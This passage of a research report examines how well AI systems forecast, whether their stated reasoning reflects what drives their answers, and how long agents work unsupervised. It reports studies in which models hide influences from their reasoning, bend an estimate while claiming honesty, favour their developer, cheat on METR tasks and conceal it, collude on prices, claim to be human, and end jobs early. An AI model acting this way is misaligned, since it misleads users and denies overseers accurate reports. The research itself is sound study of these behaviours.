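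The score for a question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome and h is the probability the team of human professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 would correspond to about 49% from the bots, and −0.26 to about 59.8%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
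|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer p-value is 0.935, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance. Together with the average, it implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly 6 points worse than the professionals to 6 points better. On the 60% example, that is the difference between about 56% and 64%. The interval clearly excludes a deficit of 20 points, so the improvement since 2025 is real. In July, Good Judgment had praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison fresh and noted that the professionals were winning "by a large margin", but that margin has since disappeared.

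One surprising outcome can decide which group scores higher in a season. If the professionals give an event a 5% chance, the bots give it 20%, and it happens, the bots gain 139 points on that question. That raises their average over 99 questions by 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the two groups in spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

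Individual results favour people more. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Luck should help the bots in such a ranking, because a few of the 274 will probably have an unusually good season, so the professionals' sweep of the top four places is hard to dismiss. Their lead had shrunk since spring, though, when they took nine of the top ten places.

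The bot team does better than this ranking suggests because it combines ten bots' forecasts, and their errors partly cancel out. But adding more bots doesn't always help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weak bots outnumbered the strong ones.

It isn't clear whether the bots will pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error is due to chance, so people are already close to the limit. If they are right, the bots' score should level off near zero. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 fits that prediction, but it is too small (p = 0.784) to rule out slow, continuing progress.

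### Money made by forecasting bots

Some developers point to their profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, which came fifth in the summer Cup, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September.

These results are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because people whose bots lose money seldom tell journalists. If all prices were fair, no betting strategy could give a trader more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. But if 55,000 traders tried, one might well succeed by luck. Few people bet that aggressively, so the Preseen developer probably has an advantage over the market.

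Such a bot could have that advantage without better judgement than the best people, because, like the political scientist's trading agent, it can cover far more contracts than a person could. Astral Codex Ten puts the number at hundreds a week. The developer also said he couldn't repeat his return, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

Human forecasters beat market prices too. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 the day before the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. The scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. Almost three-quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, which the Democrats won and where the superforecasters gave them a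 higher chance than Polymarket's prices implied. A single national swing could explain all three wins, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison didn't include an AI system.

### General models and specialised systems

Most AI systems that rival the best human forecasters are specialised systems built from general models like GPT or Claude. The general models are less accurate when used as sold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench has one leaderboard for models without a special harness, further training or external tools, and another that allows all of these. Cassi's result comes from the second.

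Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good harness improves accuracy as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so a specialised system today should be about as accurate as a general model will be in nine months. The harness only helps this much with a frontier model, and can't bring a weaker one up to the same level. Bots that won prizes used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others.

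Astral Codex Ten used the nine-month figure to estimate where the best systems stood in July 2026. On Metaculus' scale, the professionals were at about 36 points and the best specialised systems at about 31. General models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so subtracting nine months of progress from the specialised systems' score puts the best general models at about 23. At that rate, the general models would have been more than a year behind the professionals, and the specialised systems about six months behind. The bots did better than this estimate that summer, when the bot team almost matched the professionals.

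In February, Metaculus (2026) had likewise projected that general models with a standard prompt would pass its professionals in mid-2027.

The gap between general and specialised systems may have grown since Metaculus made its estimate. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, use a prompt of about thirty lines and combine five forecasts. The best of these came second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, and 18th among 173 in spring 2026. Newer models probably explain part of the drop, because other developers could upgrade during the season while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged.

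None of these competitions has published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. If the nine-month rule still holds, a general model from December 2026 should forecast about as well as the best specialised systems did in March. In the spring season, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, so the editor might get forecasts not far below professional level from an ordinary subscription. However, she would be relying on an old estimate and a model that nobody has tested against professionals.

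She could also pay for a specialised system such as FutureSearch's. When Astral Codex Ten asked it whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. At that price, a new forecast on each of the ceasefire's ninety days would cost $720. A single forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

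## Are the judgements of AI systems reasoned?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters, but a good record doesn't prove that a system reasons from the evidence. An editor following an unusual ceasefire would notice the difference, because a system that relies on past averages will miss what makes that ceasefire unusual.

Researchers can look for reasoning in three ways. They can check whether the reasons a system gives actually led to its conclusion, whether its judgements on related questions are consistent, and whether its skill carries over to questions in a different form.

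### Do the stated reasons drive the conclusion?

Most frontier models write out some reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But parts of the prompt can also influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer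 than the reasoning that mentioned it.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose developers publish their parameters, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are imprecise because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read.

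Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether the final answers of eleven frontier models disclosed the information that had influenced them. They asked questions about trivia and common misconceptions, added a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end by naming any information its answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but gave it at most once in four tries when the suggestion was left out. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it was influential, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

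Both errors could mislead the editor. Suppose she says she thinks the ceasefire has collapsed, and the system agrees. This gives her a second opinion only if the system would have reached the same conclusion without her remark, and she probably can't tell that from the answer. She can find out by asking again in a new conversation without the remark. Wrong suggestions don't often change frontier models' answers, at least. In the same experiment, they changed 0.6% to 5.9% of answers on trivia, depending on the model, and 3.1% to 11.8% on misconceptions.

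A news agent gets most of its information from searches and files, and models seem more likely to leave the influence of such information out of their stated reasoning than the influence of a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 models about contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a clue to the user's own views. When the models followed the clue, all 15 said less often that they had decided to tailor the answer if the clue came through a tool than if the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

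Preferences acquired in training can also affect a model's judgements. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged any effect on the estimate.

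In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. An unbiased model would trigger the donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gradually lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just far enough to pass a threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly asserting that its estimate was honest. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results because they developed the tasks mainly on Claude.

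These experiments can only find influences that somebody thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a partial remedy: language models propose factors that might matter, and software tests each one by changing the input. In one example, a sentence about religious affiliation changed a model's decision even though the financial details were identical.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

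If a hint changes a model's answer and its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, that reasoning is an incomplete account of what produced the answer. The model may still have reasoned. If it reads that a professor favours C, it could sensibly infer that C is more likely to be right without writing the inference down. The hint could also lead it to a good argument for C, which it then gives in full. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

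Young cites an odd result on a set of logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This might be because a helpful hint can lead to an argument that works without it, so there is less need to mention the hint.

Researchers also calculate these low rates only from the questions where the hint changed the answer, which are a small and unusual group. A model whose explanations omit the hint's influence in 90% of those cases may have reasoned properly on the far larger number of questions where the hint had no effect.

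A more direct experiment changes the reasoning itself. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into it, to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a key step, the answer didn't depend much on that step. The results varied substantially by task. An editor could run a similar test on the ceasefire. If the system lists a militia's support as a reason the ceasefire will last, she could delete that claim from the system's notes, stop it from looking the claim up again, and ask for a new estimate. If the estimate stays the same, the militia's support probably wasn't an important reason.

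### Do related probabilities agree?

Suppose a system gives the ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting ninety days and, in a separate conversation, a 30% chance of failing within ninety days. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 90%. If the system had to buy and sell bets at its own probabilities, a bettor could pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ceasefire lasts, and 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. She would spend 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happened. If the probabilities added up to 120%, she would sell the system both tickets for $1.20 and pay out $1.

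Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a forecaster's probabilities exactly when those probabilities contradict each other. Mathematicians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Researchers can check for contradictions without knowing outcomes, so they can immediately test forecasts about events years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built such tests from ten rules and found that the more consistent forecasters of the time also tended to be more accurate.

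*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the probabilities that 15 models gave for the next day's movement of a share price. In one especially inconsistent case, the probabilities were 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other, which should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. The models' Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of their probabilities, differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

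Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant remarks to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Its probabilities became less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. A real headline about the company had a similar effect, which is more worrying for a system that reads news all day. The model answered each question in a separate session, so perhaps it gave the headline a different weight each time. When they put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

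The result also depends on how researchers obtain a probability. They can ask the model to write a number, or calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to possible first words of an answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities violated the rule about opposites by 0.122 with the first method and 0.293 with the second.

Forecasts about real events can be very inconsistent too. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 news articles and asked it ForecastBench questions and their opposites. The probabilities for each pair should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (an average squared violation of 0.047). The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise all the forecasts. The typical gap fell to about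 7 points and the Brier score improved by 9.3%.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that wasn't in the probabilities, even if it was an incomplete account of how GPT-5.1 had reached them. The researchers also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts. Its revised probabilities were perfectly consistent, but the Brier score got 4% worse, which can happen when a model makes forecasts consistent by changing the more accurate ones.

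A harder test uses the law of total probability, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts for each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. Suppose a system forecasts a 30% chance that a militia will join a ceasefire, an 80% chance that the ceasefire will last if the militia joins, and a 20% chance that it will last if the militia doesn't. Its overall forecast that the ceasefire will last should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If its direct forecast is 55%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

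In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven recent models with invented problems, such as judging a claim from the track records of the sources reporting it. The direct answers differed from the weighted averages by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the gaps were equivalent to about 6 and 9 points on a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more consistent. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a system could run this check on its own estimates and warn the editor when the gap is large.

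Consistency is still a weak sign of reasoning. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is a stronger sign of faulty reasoning, because two contradictory estimates can't both follow from the same evidence.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, such as "If peacekeepers arrive, how likely is the ceasefire to last?" A causal question is about whether one event would bring about the other, such as "Would sending peacekeepers make the ceasefire last longer?" A minister deciding whether to send peacekeepers needs an answer to the causal question.

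The two answers can be very different. Suppose that of a hundred ceasefires, fifty are between governments that want peace and fifty are between governments that don't. In the first group 80% last and in the second 20% do, with or without peacekeepers. But governments that want peace invite peacekeepers more often, so forty of the first fifty ceasefires have them and only ten of the second fifty.

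Of the fifty ceasefires with peacekeepers, 34 last (32 from the first group and 2 from the second), or 68%. Of the fifty without them, 16 last, or 32%. These are the correct answers to the conditional questions, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from them that peacekeepers double a ceasefire's chances. To answer the causal question, a forecaster has to compare ceasefires within each group and then average over the groups. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, so 50% of ceasefires would last whether peacekeepers were sent everywhere or nowhere.

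An AI that is good at ordinary forecasts may be worse at either kind of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about 2025 and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The AIs didn't seem to fully understand the questions. Researchers at the institute expect this ability to improve gradually, but in 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse at it than top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap, but it doesn't appear to be out yet.

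Potash's results suggest that the newest models can handle the form of these questions. His problems included conditional probabilities and a few causal problems with a table of counts much like the one for the peacekeepers. All seven models solved the causal problems almost exactly, but the table showed which groups to compare. In a real war, the forecaster isn't given such a table and has to think of the governments' willingness herself.

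One approach is to have an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the event of interest. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for software. Astral Codex Ten reports that a company already uses a version of this method, but that nobody has studied its accuracy. The method fails if the list of circumstances leaves out the one that matters.

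Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun real events with one thing changed, such as a war without the peacekeepers. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to measure the effect. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the results might still show how much accuracy an AI loses when the questions change from ordinary to conditional to causal.

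Astral Codex Ten also asked the institute's researchers what happens when someone tells an AI to forecast as if it agreed with people who expect very fast AI progress. They said the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what such a world would be like. A person reasoning from that assumption would lower some of those estimates. But the subject is difficult for everyone, since top human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year.

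### Legal cases

Later events can't settle some questions, such as whether an air strike broke the terms of the ceasefire, so the editor can't calculate a Brier score for the answers. Courts make judgements like this every day, and researchers have given the same cases to language models and human judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o using an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant didn't. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reports that legally irrelevant factors swayed the human judges more,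 and suggests that this could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom.

GPT-4o might have done this without much legal reasoning, because the rule "uphold the decision if it follows precedent" would give the same pattern. A better test would include a precedent that seems to apply but involved importantly different facts, because a judge who understands the precedent would not apply it. A newer model might respond differently to both factors. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thinks language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

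*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. This is to be expected, since asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking 123 judges. Low variation would be valuable in a court, where similar defendants should get similar sentences, but it doesn't show good judgement, since a model that gave every defendant five years would have no variation. The study measured accuracy by how close a sentence was to the judges' average, which is a reasonable standard only if that average is right.

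Changing an irrelevant fact is a better test because nobody has to know the correct answer. The editor could swap only the names of the two governments in a report of the air strike, then ask the system again whether the strike broke the agreement. If the terms bind both sides equally, the answer should stay the same. She would have to use an invented war or make sure the system couldn't look up the real strike.

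### Is it only imitation?

Language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, so their reasoning may resemble human reasoning only on the surface. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) makes this argument about biases in decisions. For example, people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and language models can show the same bias. The paper suggests that models copy such behaviour even from scientific articles that describe it as a mistake. If so, research on human errors could make the models' errors worse.

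Researchers can test the view that a model only imitates people by checking whether it copies their aversion to losses even when this leads to a worse result. A model that weighs consequences should copy people less as the result of doing so gets worse.

Potash's problems are evidence against the simplest version of the view, that models copy only the style of a calculation. A model that did this would produce plausible but wrong numbers. The problems used invented records and numbers, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, yet all seven models solved the fully specified problems almost exactly. Training on human text may have taught these models how to do the calculation, much as a student learns from worked examples.

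The models did much worse when words like "usually" replaced the numbers and the conclusion depended on several linked claims. On those problems, their direct answers differed from the weighted averages by the equivalent of about 15 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, on a probability near 50%. News reports are more like these problems than like tables of counts.

Another reply to the imitation view is that we can't observe reasoning directly in people either. We judge whether a colleague reasons well by changing the facts and seeing whether her conclusion changes sensibly. Her own account of her reasoning is only partly reliable. Zhou and colleagues cite the view from social psychology that people infer the causes of their own behaviour. People's probabilities are also inconsistent. They often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, which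 it can't be. Anyone who treats a contradictory estimate, or an influence missing from a machine's explanation, as proof that the machine can't reason would have to say the same about people.

This reply is persuasive, but the same test result can still mean less for a model than for a person. We know from long experience which human abilities go together. A superforecaster who predicts well whether ceasefires will last can almost certainly understand a question that begins with "if", so nobody would think to test her on it. The models in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment did well on ordinary questions but had trouble with conditional ones. An editor who wants to ask an AI what would happen if peacekeepers arrived therefore needs test results on conditional questions, even if the AI's other forecasts are good.

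## How long can an AI agent work unsupervised?

The ceasefire job lasts at least three months. An editor who has to check each of the agent's conclusions saves little time by using it. Whether she can leave it alone depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it corrects them itself.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes five levels of autonomy, plus a level 0, at which a person works without AI. It ranks systems by performance on a separate scale.

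| Level | The AI's role | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and hands over minor parts |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI share the work and coordinate as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does parts of the job |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works on its own |

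A scheduled news digest is at level 2, because summarising documents is one of the paper's examples of that level and repeating the request every morning on a timer doesn't change much. A forecasting bot in a tournament is roughly at level 4, because it researches each question and submits a probability without asking anyone, though people write the questions and its developer can adjust it. The political scientist's trading agent is closer to level 3, because it searches hundreds of contracts but he decides which bets to make.

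If he let the program place its own bets, it would immediately move up a level or two with no change to the model. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that better AI makes higher levels possible, but designers still choose the level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design choice, and defines its levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes both scales and a third based on how well the agent performs its task.

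The editor can more easily judge the system's autonomy by her role as its user. She is an approver if the system holds every alert until she agrees to it. The system meets the autonomy condition only if alerts go straight to the newsroom, which makes her an observer.

Morris and colleagues expect a fully autonomous (level 5) system to work without continuous oversight but to know when to consult a person. For example, an agent can reasonably ask whether a truce in one province counts as a ceasefire, as long as it doesn't ask every day. In 2023, Morris and colleagues considered this level still out of reach.

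### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

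*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

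On this curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t) raised to a power b, where h is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the odds on a four-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to 1, so the task can't be longer than about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

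In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

The June result for GPT-5.6 Sol is even harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task rules out. If METR counts those attempts as failures, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds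 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

The cheating should concern the editor more than the exact time horizon. If she tells an agent to confirm every report with two sources, it might cite two newspapers that printed the same news agency story. METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, so the harness should keep its own record of the pages the agent opened.

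Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

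### Software tasks and news monitoring

METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can run by itself, and that agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. It also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

Most of the ceasefire job is repetition of this kind. An hourly check might take a person five minutes, and a colleague could do the next one from her notes. A model with a 16-hour horizon should manage each check, but the editor needs to know how many of the 2,160 checks in ninety days will go wrong. Keeping the notes and the estimate sound for months is harder to divide among people, and FutureSim's three-month replay tests that more directly.

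Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A five-minute check may therefore fail nearly as often as a half-hour one. The ten-minute figure for 99% reliability could also be well off, because it came from a smooth curve.

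METR's tasks are also tidier than news monitoring, because they are self-contained and software can score the results. An agent that mistakes a proposal for an agreement gets no warning like the error message a coding agent often sees when its code fails. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a horizon of 16 hours in software could have one of minutes in another field.

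### Ninety days without a failure

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through a day without a serious mistake, and the days are independent, its chance of getting through 90 days is 0.99^90, or about 40%. At 99.9% a day, the chance is 91%. To have a 90% chance of completing 90 days of hourly checks (2,160 in total) without a mistake, the agent can make only about one mistake per 20,000 checks on average.

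Independence means that a failure on one day doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. METR's data suggest this is unrealistic. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent might similarly assess most wars well but always misread one government's statements.

In the extreme case, the agent makes no mistakes on 99 wars out of 100 and gets the other one wrong every day. Its average reliability is still 99% a day, but the chance of ninety days without a failure is 99% instead of 40%. For an editor following the hundredth war, the agent is wrong on all ninety days. She could discover this with little effort by checking its work closely for the first week.

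These calculations also treat one mistake as the end of the job, but an agent may be able to fix its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance each day of writing something false in its notes. If it never finds its errors, the notes will be wrong on an average of about 35% of the ninety days. If it has a 50% chance each day of finding and fixing an existing error, they will be wrong on only about 2%. Reducing the daily error rate to 0.1%, with no repairs, would leave them wrong on about 4%, so in this example repairing errors helps more than making a tenth as many. However, correcting the notes can't undo an alert that the newsroom has already published.

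### A simulated year of business

Early tests suggested that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine, a long job made up of simple steps. Every model had runs that went off course, and some ended in "meltdown" loops from which the agent rarely recovered. A full context window didn't explain these failures.

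Agents have become much better at working unsupervised for long periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the site. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. The best agents used their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration.

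Part of the improvement may come from the harness, because the second version added better tools for notes and reminders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result. That figure is not the score of a person who ran the machine.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts longer than most other tests. A slide from AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference, lists it at about 2,000 turns and the other tests shown at 175 or fewer.

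Agents had more trouble running a larger business. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse and pays for every visit to restock one. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules. This is another reason to use ordinary code for any part of the ceasefire job that a rule can cover.

Agents left alone may also pursue a goal in ways their owner wouldn't approve of. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the vending simulation in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. The models began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

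Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that an agent running a vending machine at Anthropic's office at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts. Andon Labs has since given another agent $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, but the company says it monitors every interaction.

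In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, the project's page listed 15 businesses with 12 sales in total. All had lost money, from $18 to $503 each. Many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and the test has no human group for comparison.

### A season of football betting

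Betting is more like the ceasefire job, because the agent has to turn evidence into probabilities and revise them as results arrive. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had agents bet on all 120 matchdays of the English Premier League's 2023–24 season. The agents received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and got new data after every matchday.

The test is named after the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r for each pound staked, the bettor should stake a fraction (rp − (1 − p))/r of her money. At even odds, where r is 1, someone who believes she has a 60% chance of winning stakes 20%. If her true chance is 50%, repeatedly staking that much will slowly ruin her. Each win multiplies her money by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so after sixty wins and sixty losses she has 0.96 to the 60th power,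 or about 9%, of what she started with. Many careful bettors therefore stake only part of what the formula recommends.

All five models lost money on average over five runs each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
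| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Bookmakers are hard to beat, partly because of their margin of about 5.3%. But the rules allowed penny bets, so an agent that saw no advantage could have staked £1.20 of its £220 over the season and finished ahead of all five averages. One GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after concluding that it couldn't beat the market. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

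In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the job finished before the season ended. One Kimi run produced six final reports. An editor would find such a premature finish as hard to notice as a paused ChatGPT task.

Other agents noticed a problem without fixing it. In one run, Opus 4.6 judged its apparent advantage on a Burnley match implausible, then followed its statistical model anyway. Kimi wrote a correct function for sizing its bets, never used it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. Runs that kept retraining their models and adjusting their strategy lost 11.1% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70.0%. The stronger models adapted more often, so adapting may explain only part of the difference.

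### Office work

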